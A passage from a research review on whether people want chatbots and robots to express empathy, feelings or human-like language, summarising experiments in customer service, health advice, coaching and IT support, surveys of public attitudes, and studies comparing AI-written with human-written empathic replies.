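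The two effects can offset each other, which would explain why cheerful bots had less effect than anticipated, as reported in Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don’t Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022). According to Carrilho and colleagues' summary of the findings, customers who wanted a friendly relationship responded well to positive emotion, while those who wanted a simple transaction responded badly or not at all. Positive emotion consistently worked better when it came from human employees.

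The same three researchers (Han, Yin and Zhang, 2022) then studied empathy with unhappy customers in *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service*. They proposed that its effect depends on what the chatbot is sorry about, and found suggestive evidence for this in laboratory experiments. Empathy over a customer's bad experience with a product made the chatbot seem warmer and improved ratings of the service. Empathy over the chatbot's own failure made it seem less competent and lowered those ratings. A chatbot that sympathises about misreading an order number, for example, draws attention to its own mistake.

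Their later work is less favourable to empathy. University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (2026) describes three experiments, including one with a live language model, in which chatbots acknowledged and mirrored customers' negative emotions. The messages often caused reactance, the resistance people feel when something threatens their control or oversteps a boundary. Customers then considered the chatbot less competent and were less satisfied with the service. Empathy from a human employee still helped, according to University of South Florida's *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026). Neither summary gives the size of the effect, so it is hard to compare with the gains that Rohden and Espartel measured.

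Customers here disliked the idea that a machine could recognise and respond to their emotions, whether or not it claimed to have any itself, which is a different objection from the one to cheerful bots. The chatbot also brought up their emotions when they wanted a remedy.

Customers' satisfaction with an AI seems to depend heavily on the remedy it offers. In a 2023 study by Zhu and colleagues, which Carrilho and colleagues summarise, customers were less satisfied with an AI than with a human when offered only a gesture such as an apology, but equally satisfied with both when offered money. In three experiments of their own, Carrilho and colleagues compared voice assistants with human employees after a service failure. Customers thought the company cared less about their needs when an AI handled the problem, but only when the task called for emotional skill. Because these studies compare AI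 with people, they don't show whether a more empathic AI would have done better.

Messages about feelings may help in some situations. Carrilho and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Haupt and colleagues of "empathy-seeking" messages, in which a chatbot asks for the customer's understanding. They worked better after two failures than after one, and when customers held the chatbot responsible. Proposing a solution worked better when customers thought the mistake was their own. These results may not contradict Han and colleagues' finding about a bot's own failures, because asking for understanding is different from telling customers how they must feel.

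### Health advice and coaching

People asking about their health may have more use for sympathy than people looking for a parcel. In *Should Machines Express Sympathy and Empathy?* (2018), Liu and Sundar tested this with a chatbot that gave advice on a sensitive personal problem. In their first experiment, 158 people read a conversation with the chatbot. In the second, 88 people chatted with it themselves. Besides an advice-only version, there were three versions with emotional wording, and Penn State's *Empathetic machines favored by skeptics but might creep out believers* gives an example of each:

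- The sympathetic version said "I am sorry to hear that."
- The version labelled cognitive empathy said "That issue can be quite disturbing."
- The version labelled affective empathy said "I understand your anxiety about the situation."

People generally preferred the emotional versions to plain advice. The sympathetic and "affective" versions worked best, while the "cognitive" one seemed detached. These labels are debatable, since "I understand your anxiety" doesn't claim to share the feeling. The more successful sentences may have worked because they addressed the user, whereas "that issue can be quite disturbing" comments on the problem.

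The people most sceptical that machines can have emotions liked the chatbot's sympathy most, while those who thought machines might have emotions reacted negatively. This makes it harder to argue that people object to emotional machines because they believe machines can't feel. Liu suggests that most participants took the expressions as "courtesies". A sceptic can accept "I am sorry to hear that" as a polite phrase, while someone who thinks the chatbot might mean it has more reason to find it strange. The second experiment had only about 22 people per version. Opinions about machine feelings may also have shifted since 2018, which could change the balance between the two groups.

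*Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots* (Seitz, 2024) helps explain how sympathy can be both welcome and off-putting. Seitz compared neutral replies with three kinds of empathy: feeling with the user, feeling sorry for the user, and offering practical help out of concern. All three made the chatbot seem warmer, which increased people's trust and willingness to use it. But the two kinds that expressed feelings also made it seem less authentic, which cancelled part of the gain in trust. Seitz had predicted that practical help would avoid this problem because it doesn't imply that the chatbot has an inner life. When he repeated the test with conversations between people, expressing feelings did not have the same drawback.

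On this account, a chatbot's sympathy can help overall, as Liu and Sundar found, but less than it could. A health chatbot might convey warmth without the drawback by offering to find a nearby clinic or draft questions for the doctor.

Both studies covered short encounters, but Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, followed people for six weeks while a WhatsApp chatbot coached them to exercise more. They built three versions of the chatbot on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. One had instructions not to be empathetic, and another kept the model's usual manner. The third looked for cues that call for empathy, such as "I could have done better", and chose its response from strategies that healthcare professionals use. Each participant switched to a different version every week.

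Participants could hardly tell the versions apart. They rated the most empathetic one 4.96 for empathy and the one told not to be empathetic 4.62, which was not a significant difference. Current language models are friendly by default, so a "neutral" version may still be friendly, and comparisons like this one can understate the effect of a cold assistant.

The version without empathy scored slightly higher for usefulness (4.06 against 3.87 out of five) and for relieving stress (3.72 against 3.22), but neither difference was statistically significant. However, people's intention to follow the advice changed more favourably with the empathetic version, by about 0.08 points a week on a five-point scale. Their confidence that they could follow it showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues suggest that a warm tone can influence people who don't notice it, in which case satisfaction ratings would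 not capture all of empathy's effects.

The evidence for this idea is thin. The analysis included only 13 of the 33 people who started, and 16 had dropped out before trying all three versions. The two favourable trends only narrowly passed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.031 and 0.047), and the researchers ran many tests. Step counts did not differ reliably between versions.

Before the study, 106 people had also said what they wanted from such a coach. On a scale from "more direct" to "more empathetic", they leaned towards direct. They leaned much more clearly towards personalised advice, but that preference may have limits too. UC Santa Barbara's *Paging Doctor Robot?* found that people who believed they were chatting with an AI doctor thought it more intrusive, and were less likely to follow its advice, when it used their first name and mentioned their medical history, although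 they expected a human doctor to do both.

### What patients think of the replies

Much health research measures whether an AI's written replies seem more empathic than a doctor's, not whether empathy helps. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2025) pooled 13 studies of ChatGPT and found that the AI's replies were rated 0.87 standard deviations more empathic on average. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random AI reply would be rated more empathic than a random human reply about 73 times in 100. However, the review criticises these studies for considering only text and for relying on proxy raters, who judge empathy on patients' behalf.

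Some studies did have patients or members of the public rate the answers. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Armbruster and colleagues, in which 64 patients rated answers to 100 real patient questions without knowing who had written them. For empathy, ChatGPT's answers averaged 4.18 out of five, while the physicians' averaged 2.70. In a smaller study covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, 30 lay participants were more satisfied with AI replies than with clinicians'. Patients and outsiders both seem to rate AI above clinicians, at least for written answers.

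These raters judged whole replies, so warmth may not account for all of the AI's advantage. The advantage also isn't universal. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026), 30 healthcare professionals rated explanations about end-of-life care in intensive care. They gave AI-only and physician-only texts about the same scores for empathy, and scored AI drafts that a physician had revised higher than both. About 85% of the revised texts scored at least four out of five, compared with roughly 43% of the others.

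### Office help, teaching and coding

At work, an assistant's emotional tone can change how good it seems without changing what it gets done. In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI*, Brun, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 30 people an invented computer problem, such as Word crashing whenever it opened, and an invented emotional state, such as having had a rough day. One chatbot scored the emotion in each message and adjusted its tone to match. The other had instructions to stay stoic and focus on the problem. Both ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

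About two-thirds of participants said the chatbot had solved their problem, with no significant difference between the versions. Negative feelings fell by similar amounts. But participants trusted the emotion-sensitive chatbot more (4.14 against 3.13 out of five). They were also more confident that it could handle complex queries (4.29 against 3.50) and more willing to use it again.

Brun and colleagues suggest that people may trust such a system too much. An office worker who feels an assistant is on their side may check its spreadsheet formula less carefully. The participants in their study were friends and relatives of the student researchers, and the problems were imaginary. The comparison chatbot was also designed to be stoic, so some of the difference may reflect dislike of a cold assistant rather than enjoyment of a warm one.

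None of these experiments compares an empathic tutor with a neutral one, or tests emotional language in a coding assistant. The exercise coach is the closest to a tutor, because it too depends on people's continued effort between sessions. If its results carried over, encouragement might help a student keep practising even if the student rated a blunter tutor as more useful. But a sympathetic tutor may also give away the answer, a risk that exercise coaching doesn't have. For coding, the help-desk study is a reason to check whether programmers accept faulty code more readily from a friendlier assistant, as well as whether they like the assistant.

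### How the results compare with what people say they want

Customer service was near the top of the list in the 2023 survey of technology workers, but the experiments only partly support that choice. Friendliness improved routine bookings, but acknowledging a dissatisfied customer's emotions often made matters worse. Survey respondents may have imagined a system that notices when they have run out of patience and quickly transfers them to a person, rather than one that tells them how frustrated they must be. The question "Would you like the AI to perceive your emotions?" covers both kinds of response.

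The survey's finding that few people want simulated feelings fits Seitz's results on authenticity. It fits less well with Liu and Sundar's results, where "I am sorry to hear that" was among the most successful replies. That sentence simulates an emotion, but people hear it from strangers every day and rarely take it as a sign of grief. A survey question about simulated emotion probably makes people think of something more dramatic, so their answers may understate how willing they are to accept ordinary politeness from a machine.

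In the exercise study, people leaned towards a direct coach beforehand and did not clearly favour the empathetic coach afterwards, yet the empathetic coach may have done slightly more to change their intentions. If larger studies confirm this, the design users like would differ from the one that helps them follow advice.

| Application | Behaviour tested | What users preferred | What went wrong |
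|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels and bookings (Rohden and Espartel) | Friendlier wording | The friendlier bot | Nothing, but no customer had a complaint |
| Customer service (Juquelier and colleagues) | Empathic replies | Usually the empathic bot | Empathy could do harm when customers were short of time |
| Complaints (Crolic and colleagues) | A human name, picture and "I" | The plain bot if angry, the human-like one if sad | Human-like features raised expectations that the bot did not meet |
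| Complaints (University of South Florida) | Acknowledging and mirroring negative emotions | Service without this from a bot | Customers felt that the bot had overstepped |
| Health advice (*Should Machines Express Sympathy and Empathy?*) | Sympathy and empathy | Emotional replies over plain advice | People who thought machines might feel reacted badly |
| Health advice (Seitz) | Expressed feelings or practical help | Any empathy over none | Expressed feelings seemed less authentic |
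| Exercise coaching (Li and colleagues) | Responses to emotional cues | No clear preference | Participants could barely tell the versions apart |
| IT support (Brun and colleagues) | A tone matched to the user's mood | The emotion-sensitive bot | Trust rose although the bot solved no more problems |

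## Do people want an AI to express feelings of its own or to sound human?

Most people who answer surveys about robots and chatbots do not want a machine to have feelings or claim them. They tolerate polite phrases such as "happy to help", and they are more open to feelings in a companion robot than in one that cleans floors. People's views on whether a machine should sound human are less clear. Raters slightly prefer replies that sound less human, but people who chat with a chatbot trust it more when it is warm than when it is cold.

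### Why a machine that feels seems eerie

Gray and Wegner tested their explanation of the uncanny valley in three small experiments. In the first, people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, watched a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its lifelike face, while others saw only the wiring at its back. Average unease on a five-point scale was 1.77 for the face and 1.32 for the wiring, both close to "not at all". People who saw the face also thought the robot was more capable of feeling pain and fear, but no better at planning.

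The second experiment did not use a face. Participants read about a supercomputer that was merely powerful, could plan and control itself, or could feel hunger and fear, with about 15 people reading each version. Average unease was 1.22 for the merely powerful computer, 1.36 for the one that could plan and 3.27 for the one that could feel. In the third experiment, which described a man instead of a computer, people were more uneasy about a man described as unable to feel pain, pleasure or fear (2.88) than about a man who could not plan (1.98) or a normal man (1.88).

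Gray and Wegner conclude that people regard feeling as fundamental to humans and expect machines to lack it, so a feeling computer and an unfeeling man are both unnerving. One of their own checks doesn't fit this conclusion well. When 28 people rated how well words for feeling and words for agency described typical humans and typical computers, the gap between humans and computers was no wider for feeling than for agency. Gray and Wegner reply that unease reveals deeper expectations than such ratings do. They also accept that familiarity plays a part, since people already use machines that carry out plans. If unfamiliarity is the main cause, the unease should fade as emotional machines become common.

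Later studies with more participants found the same pattern, but it was weaker. *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine* (Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that used written descriptions of new robots. Participants found a robot that could feel eerier than one that could plan, and one that could plan eerier than a simple tool. The differences were smaller when the robot worked in nursing, and giving it a gender did not change them.

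In *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*, Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024) calculated from the earlier data that the feeling robot and the tool differed by d = 1.08 when the description named no setting, which is more than twice a medium effect.

They then ran two experiments of their own with a robot called Ellix. On a seven-point scale, 391 German-speaking participants gave Ellix an average eeriness of 3.38 when it could think and feel, and 1.91 when it only followed instructions. Among 617 US participants, the averages were 3.78 and 2.40. Even the Ellix that could think and feel scored below the midpoint of the scale. The experiments combined thinking with feeling, so they cannot show which of the two caused the unease. In the German-speaking group, the eeriness gap between the two versions was about 2 points for people with little interest in technology and about 1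 point for those with a lot.

All these descriptions presented the machine's feelings as a fact. A chatbot only produces sentences about feelings, and most people do not believe them. In Ladak and colleagues' study, people rated a robot dog called Jennie as the AI most capable of feeling, but still far below an ant. They also cite a US national survey in which 10% of people believed that ChatGPT was sentient. However, *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat and Manoli, 2025) suggests that companions which recognise and express emotions may lead people to think of AI as sentient.

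### What kind of mind people want in a robot

A person can find a machine eerie and still want it, so some researchers have asked people directly what they want. In 2017, Bertram Malle and Stuti Thapa Magar asked people which mental abilities they would like a robot to have. People generally wanted a logical robot without emotions but capable of empathy. Malle and Magar found no difference in these preferences between robots for the home, nursing and the military.

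Nääs, Thellman and Ziemke (2025), in *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, studied the same question with 271 people in Sweden and a wider range of robots. Each participant imagined one robot (surgical, military, cleaning, companion, educational or customer-service) and used sliders from 0 (no ability) to 100 (full ability) to show how much of each of 12 abilities they wanted it to have. Six abilities concerned agency, such as planning and reasoning, and six concerned experience, such as happiness and pain.

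People wanted every robot to have much more agency (the ability to think) than experience (the ability to feel). Average agency scores were between 68.9 and 75.6 for five of the six robots. The cleaning robot scored 58.5, perhaps because it has little to decide. Average experience scores were between 24.9 and 28.6 for five robots and 41.6 for the companion, which many participants pictured as small and cute, like a pet.

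The comments help explain these scores. Of the 84 people who left a usable comment, 46 wanted a robot without feelings. One wrote of a service robot, "I find it unsettling to give robots an emotional life." Seven wanted a robot that would understand people's feelings without having any. One of them thought a surgical robot should know how much pain a procedure would cause a patient, but did not want the robot to feel pain. Another seven worried about the robot itself. One compared owning an emotional robot to owning a slave, and others did not want the robot to suffer. Some people therefore object to machine feelings out of concern for the machine, which an eeriness scale would not measure.

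These participants can consistently want empathy without emotion because they are describing cognitive empathy, which means understanding a feeling without necessarily sharing it. Researchers classify empathy in different ways, which can change their results. Malle's lecture slides, *Perceived Mind and Morality of Machines*, list "can have empathy for others" as an emotional capacity, while Nääs and colleagues suggest that it may belong with agency, alongside reasoning about other people's goals.

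Malle also separates positive from negative emotions when measuring which abilities people want, whereas Nääs and colleagues average them. One of their participants saw no point in a robot that panicked or felt pain but had no objection to one that felt joy and satisfaction. On an averaged scale, that person might look lukewarm about feelings in general.

The sample was well educated and young, with 77% of participants aged 18 to 25. Women wanted slightly more experience in a robot than men did (33.3 against 27.0), and people without a computing education wanted slightly more than those with one (31.4 against 24.8).

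Preferences about theory of mind seem to depend more on what the machine is for. A survey by Thellman and colleagues (2023), summarised by Nääs and colleagues, asked about abilities such as having beliefs about what a human intends. People wanted these abilities more in self-driving cars than in virtual agents, which the researchers suspected was because a car's mistakes can kill. Pedestrians benefit when a car correctly guesses that they are about to cross the road, but shoppers may not benefit when a sales robot guesses what they are willing to pay.

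### Why robot studies show less difference between settings

In the 2023 survey of technology workers, the wish for emotional skill varied widely between tasks. Malle and Magar found no such variation, and Nääs and colleagues found one clear exception for feelings. Much of this contrast arises because the survey counted anyone who wanted at least one of three skills, whereas the robot researchers asked mainly about the machine's own feelings. Only 35% of the technology workers wanted simulated emotion on average, so they may have disagreed with the participants in the robot studies less than it seems from the headline figures.

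The choice of settings matters too. Malle and Magar compared robots in homes, nursing and the military, none of which existed mainly to keep someone company. When Nääs and colleagues added a companion, it stood out from the other roles. Most chatbot surveys include companionship, coaching or emotional support, where people have more reason to want warmth.

The design of the robot study may also have hidden some differences between settings. Each participant in Sweden saw only one robot, whereas each technology worker answered for many applications and could compare them. With only about 45 people per robot, Nääs and colleagues could also have missed modest differences. Their results are good evidence that people want little feeling in most robots, but weaker evidence that the setting hardly matters.

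### What the British public said about chatbots

Chatbots already say that they are happy, sorry or excited. The UK AI Security Institute's *Should AI systems behave like people?* analyses responses from 1,498 of the 1,583 UK adults surveyed in March 2024. Half of the respondents saw each statement and half saw its reverse, to offset people's tendency to agree with survey statements.

| Subject | More sceptical of human-like AI | Less sceptical |
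|---|---|---|
| Customer service should make clear whether an agent is a human or an AI | 68% agreed | 16% disagreed |
| It will soon be impossible to tell whether an AI is human | 59% were worried | 21% were not |
| Expressing joy or loneliness | 61% opposed it | 19% accepted it |
| Saying it is "happy to help" | 26% objected | 52% accepted it |
| A personal relationship with an AI, even if it eases loneliness | 65% opposed it | 17% accepted it |
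| Sexually explicit replies | 69% would prevent them | 15% would not |
| Swearing or using slang | 64% opposed it | 19% accepted it |
| Being funny and offbeat | 48% preferred a stiff, formal AI | 22% preferred an informal one |
| Responding on controversial topics | 48% preferred a refusal | 30% preferred a response |

Most respondents seem to object to a chatbot that claims an inner life, but not to every emotional word. The contrast between "happy to help" and joy suggests this, because people use the first out of politeness and the second to describe how they feel. The success of "I am sorry to hear that" in the health advice experiments fits the same distinction.

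Respondents split 46% to 31% on whether chatbots should behave as realistically as possible. The published wording doesn't make clear which side was larger, but according to the Institute's summary, many people were happy for AI to talk in a realistically human way. People also thought it wrong to insult a chatbot. They were unsure whether an AI could behave immorally or take the blame for its actions, and the most common answer to all four questions about this was "neither agree nor disagree / don't know".

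Many respondents were also uncertain whether a chatbot may express beliefs, preferences or emotions, and "neither" or "don't know" was the most common answer to three of the four questions about this. About a third of the sample had never used a chatbot. Those who had were more relaxed about "happy to help" and phrases such as "I think". Experience may make people more tolerant of such language, or people who already tolerate it may be more likely to try chatbots.

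The survey also took place two months before OpenAI demonstrated a GPT-4o voice that laughed, teased and flirted, so most respondents were judging text. Later that year, most people in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' ten-country study wanted a more humanlike AI. But they were judging a chatbot they had just used, while the British respondents were considering rules for chatbots in general.

Public disapproval may also be a poor guide to how many people form close relationships with AI. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent poll in which nearly a third of Americans reported an emotionally intimate or romantic relationship with an AI system. This poll and the earlier one covered different countries and asked different questions, so they do not show that opinion has changed.

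### How human should a reply sound?

Researchers can also look at which replies people choose. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, developed a score called HumT for how human a text sounds. They put "He said", "She said" or "It said" in front of the text and use GPT-2, an old language model, to estimate the probability of each combination. The score is the natural logarithm of a ratio:

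HumT = ln [(P("He said" + text) + P("She said" + text)) ÷ P("It said" + text)]

"Hello!" gets a positive score because people say it far more often than things do, while a block of computer code gets a negative one. The researchers average 100 calculations to reduce noise. They use only the first 300 characters of each text, so an opening such as "Happy to help!" can affect the score considerably. Four people rated samples of the texts and mostly agreed about which sounded human, and the scores matched their judgements reasonably well.

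The researchers then compared preferred and rejected replies in five datasets, with more than 400,000 examples in total. The preferred replies scored lower in all five. The gap was largest in PRISM, whose participants also chose between chatbot replies. Its rejected replies averaged 0.08 and its preferred ones 0.04. These scores are logarithms of ratios of about 1.08 and 1.04, so the preferred replies were about 4% less human-like on this measure. The 4% refers to the wording of the replies, not to how many people preferred the plainer ones.

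In another dataset, from a website where users compare two chatbots, the replies users preferred were less human-like within every topic, including life advice and creative writing, where replies sounded more human overall. For greetings in PRISM, the preferred replies were about 3% more human-like, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers found no significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

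These results are consistent, but people may not have been choosing based on tone. In one example, a user asked how to make some code run asynchronously. The rejected reply began "No problem, I can help you with that!", while the preferred one went straight to a list of methods. In another, a user asked a chatbot how old it was, and in the rejected reply it claimed to be 30. People could have rejected the first reply because it was slow to get to the answer and the second because it was false, without having a view on how human a chatbot should sound.

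A smaller test by Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky comes closer to isolating tone. They retrained Meta's Llama 3 on 500 pairs of replies in which people had preferred the less human-like one. Annotators then compared the retrained model with the original on 500 requests where the retrained model's replies sounded clearly less human. They preferred the retrained model for 40% of the requests and the original for 36%, which was not a significant difference. The training made the model less human-like without putting people off, but they didn't clearly like it better.

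The annotators' comments show why opinion was so evenly divided. Some liked the original for being "friendly" and "personable". Others found the plainer replies "more to the point", and one disliked it when AIs "pretend to care about things they can't physically care about". Only this last annotator was objecting to professed feelings, since someone can want shorter answers and still want warmth.

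### What people hear as human

Making a chatbot's reply sound less human takes more than deleting "I feel". In *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025), 350 US participants marked whatever sounded human in chatbot replies and then rewrote the replies to sound less human. Because the participants were following instructions, their edits show what sounds human to them, not what they prefer.

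In about 80% of the 700 examples, at least one of the two people who read the reply found something human-like. Readers noticed feelings or opinions in 46%, social skills in 42%, signs of thinking in 40%, a sense of self in 38% and physical actions in 18%. Many of the edits were predictable, such as removing "I", apologies and questions about how the user felt. More surprisingly, some participants thought that long answers, expressions of doubt and even spelling mistakes sounded human.

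Removing all of these expressions would remove useful information along with the false feelings. "I'm not sure" can sound human, but it also warns the user that an answer may be wrong. Some edits also failed to remove the human-like claims they targeted. One participant changed a chatbot's claim to have been a young teenager from 2008 to 2012 into a claim to have been a young AI, which still gave it an invented childhood.

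Afterwards, many participants said they found human-like replies easier to deal with, more natural and more entertaining. Many also worried about deception, manipulation or dependence, and some called such replies "creepy" or "dystopian". One participant marked "Great!" as human-like but added that chatbots so often open with a stock phrase that doing so no longer seemed very human. If other users react the same way, stock phrases such as "happy to help" may come to sound machine-like.

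### Warmth, competence and two kinds of empathy

Kadambi and colleagues separated qualities that most studies mix together. They had 115 people (average age 21) chat with Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, US history, healthy living or relationships. They varied the chatbot's warmth and competence for 58 participants, and its cognitive and affective empathy for the other 57. They set each quality to a minimal, medium or maximal level, and participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two exchanges.

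| Change from minimal to maximal | Human-likeness | Trust | Usefulness | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 | +0.53 | +0.76 |
| Competence | No clear effect | +2.31 | +3.02 | +0.41 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 | +0.87 | +0.24 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No clear effect | No clear effect | +0.27 |

Competence increased trust far more than warmth did, but warmth still helped. Language that seemed to share the user's feelings made the chatbot seem more human-like and made users feel slightly closer to it, but did not make them trust it more or find it more useful. This fits survey results, in which more people want understanding than simulated feeling. Personal topics made the chatbot seem more human than factual ones did, but had no clear effect on trust.

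The two kinds of empathy partly overlapped, however. Instructions to show more affective empathy raised participants' ratings of the chatbot's understanding by 0.46 points, compared with 0.31 for cognitive empathy. Cognitive empathy also made the chatbot seem more competent, by about 0.8 points, so people may have trusted it more because it gave better answers rather than because they felt understood.

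Kadambi and colleagues found that the effect of a chatbot's warmth on how human it seemed did not depend significantly on its competence. Their analysis therefore does not support their claim that a friendly but incompetent chatbot seemed less human.

### How warmth can raise trust and still lose a comparison

The experiment with Gemini agrees with others in which warmth helped, such as the help-desk study where people trusted the emotion-sensitive chatbot more. It seems to conflict with the large datasets in which people chose the less human-like reply. Part of the explanation may be that people judge different things in the two kinds of study. Someone who sees two replies side by side can tell at once that one opens with pleasantries while the other answers the question. In a conversation, people see only one reply at a time, and a friendly opening affects their impression of the chatbot.

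This explanation has limits, because some of the people in the datasets were ordinary users choosing between answers to their own questions, not detached judges. Kadambi and colleagues' participants also had only a few exchanges with each version of the chatbot, rather than months of use. Li and colleagues' six-week exercise study cannot settle the matter either, because people barely noticed the difference between its coaches.

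The amount of warmth may explain more. In the Gemini experiment, trust rose when warmth went from minimal to medium, but barely rose further at maximal. Training had already made most of the chatbots in the datasets friendly, so raters may have been choosing between enough warmth and too much, where the extra made the answer longer without adding trust. If so, people would reject a cold assistant and also edit out some of a typical chatbot's friendliness.

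A study could test this by giving people identical answers in cold, moderate and very warm tones. They could compare single replies on the first day and rate the chatbot again after several weeks of use. If they preferred another version to the very warm one at first but trusted the very warm one more by the end, the difference between single replies and long conversations would matter most. If they preferred the moderate version both times, the amount of warmth would be the better explanation.

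## Why do people choose human empathy when they rate AI empathy higher?

People seem to choose a human because they want another person's attention and care. They rate the AI's reply higher because it is usually better written and perhaps because they expected little of it. Neither tendency is universal. The preference for humans was modest in the experiments that gave this pattern its name, and in later experiments most people chose the AI over a live chat with a stranger. Knowing that a reply comes from an AI seems to matter most when the reply claims to share the user's feelings, and least when it only shows understanding.

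### Choosing between two decks

In the first two card-deck studies by Wenger and colleagues, each participant chose either a human or an AI to respond to each of 20 imagined situations of physical or emotional suffering. Five undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, and GPT-4o wrote the AI replies from the same instructions. The third study compared the AI with stronger human writers, who were trained crisis responders and online workers whose writing raters had judged highly empathic. In the fourth study, people described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each, knowing that they would receive real replies to two of them. Each human reply came from a different online worker.

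| Study | Participants | Writers of the human replies | Human chosen | AI's lead in empathy ratings (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 online workers | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 students | Crisis responders and selected online workers | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 online workers | Online workers | 58.4% | 0.26 |

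The first study's rating is an average that also includes feelings such as comfort and connection. In the other three studies, participants separately rated how heard the reply made them feel, and the AI scored higher by similar margins.

Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". The preference for humans is fairly weak, however. A 57.1% share is about 11.4 human choices out of 20, compared with 10 if people had no preference. In the first and fourth studies, about a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time. In the fourth, fewer than half chose a human for most of their situations. Daryl Cameron, one of the researchers, said in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that people who used AI often were no more willing than others to choose its empathy.

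The AI's lead in the ratings was more than four times as large against the research assistants as against the selected writers and crisis responders. The AI's replies also did not reliably feel more authentic, or make participants feel more connected to the writer, than the replies from this stronger group.

### People rated only what they had chosen

People rated only replies from the deck they picked, so Wenger and colleagues compared each person's ratings of AI replies with their ratings of human replies. This means a few harsh or generous raters could not have produced the result. But people may have picked the two decks in different situations. For example, someone might pick the human deck after a father's death and the AI deck after a minor injury. If no written message is adequate to a death, the human replies would be rated lower even if they were just as good.

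The fourth study is also limited because it could compare ratings only from the about 119 people who had chosen both a human and AI at least once and rated a reply from each. People who always chose a human never rated an AI reply, and they may be the ones who would have liked one least.

An earlier experiment avoided the selection problem by assigning replies at random. In 2024, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak asked people to describe a complex situation they were dealing with, then gave them a reply from either a person or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. They also varied whether the reply was labelled as human or AI. According to Wenger and colleagues, AI-written replies made people feel more heard, but the AI label made them feel less heard. Selection therefore cannot be the whole reason AI replies score well.

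A review of later research, *AI-Generated Empathy*, reports the same two opposing effects, along with a continuing preference for human empathy.

### Identical replies under two labels

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) had an AI write every reply to isolate the effect of labelling replies as human or AI. Their nine studies had 6,282 participants. In the first, people described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read a reply that the researchers said came from either an AI or another participant.

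People who believed that a person had written the reply rated it as more empathic, a small-to-medium effect (d = 0.34). Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the experiment with 272 people and a newer model and found a somewhat larger effect (d = 0.47). Both groups in the replication rated the replies above 8 out of 10 for empathy on average, so even replies labelled as AI seemed very empathic.

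Rubin and colleagues found the label effect with short and long replies, different delays and different language models. Participants who suspected that their supposedly human partner had used AI also rated the reply as less empathic. Zhao found only a weak trend in this direction, possibly because the sample was smaller.

The researchers also had the AI write replies that each emphasised one kind of empathy. Replies that showed understanding received almost the same ratings whether they were labelled as human or AI, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* The label mattered more for replies that claimed to share the participant's feelings or expressed concern and a wish to help, which participants found more empathic when they believed a human had written them.

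*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found a weaker label effect among people judging advice meant for someone else. In two experiments, with 641 and 500 participants, people rated advice that GPT-4 or human writers wrote for a friend facing a breakup. They rated the AI's advice as better, more understanding and more caring, regardless of its label. In the first experiment, the label made no significant difference. However, the researchers excluded 288 of the original 931 participants because they could not correctly recall their instructions.

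The second experiment repeated the label on every page, with a picture of a person or a robot. This time, the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality (3.60 against 3.91 out of five) and of shared feeling (3.08 against 3.41). Its effect on perceived care narrowly missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance (p = 0.012, with a threshold of 0.01), and the evidence for an effect on perceived understanding was weaker (p = 0.04). Festor and colleagues present their results as a challenge to earlier work, but much as in Rubin and colleagues' studies, the loss was clearest for shared feeling and least clear for understanding.

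The contrast between recipients and onlookers may also explain why participants in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments still preferred AI replies after learning who wrote them. An onlooker can admire how a message is written without caring whether anyone meant it, which may matter to the person it addresses.

### Waiting for a person

Rubin and colleagues also offered people a choice between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human. Many chose to wait. They expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely. Those who chose the AI were mostly curious about it or wanted a quick answer.

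Published accounts differ on how long people would wait for a human reply. BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that people would wait days or weeks. Nautilus reports that 40% would wait up to two years and that the other 60% preferred the chatbot's immediate reply. Comfort that arrived two years late would help few people, so many of the 40% were probably rejecting the AI rather than planning to wait. Still, a majority accepted the AI when a human reply would take long enough.

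### When people do not get the partner they chose

People who want to talk to a human often turn to an AI because nobody is available. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Participants recalled an emotional experience from the past month, said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant, and then had a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, assigned at random. They knew whether their partner was an AI or a human. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the next, and human listeners received the same instructions to be supportive. The main analysis covered 944 people who had shared an experience.

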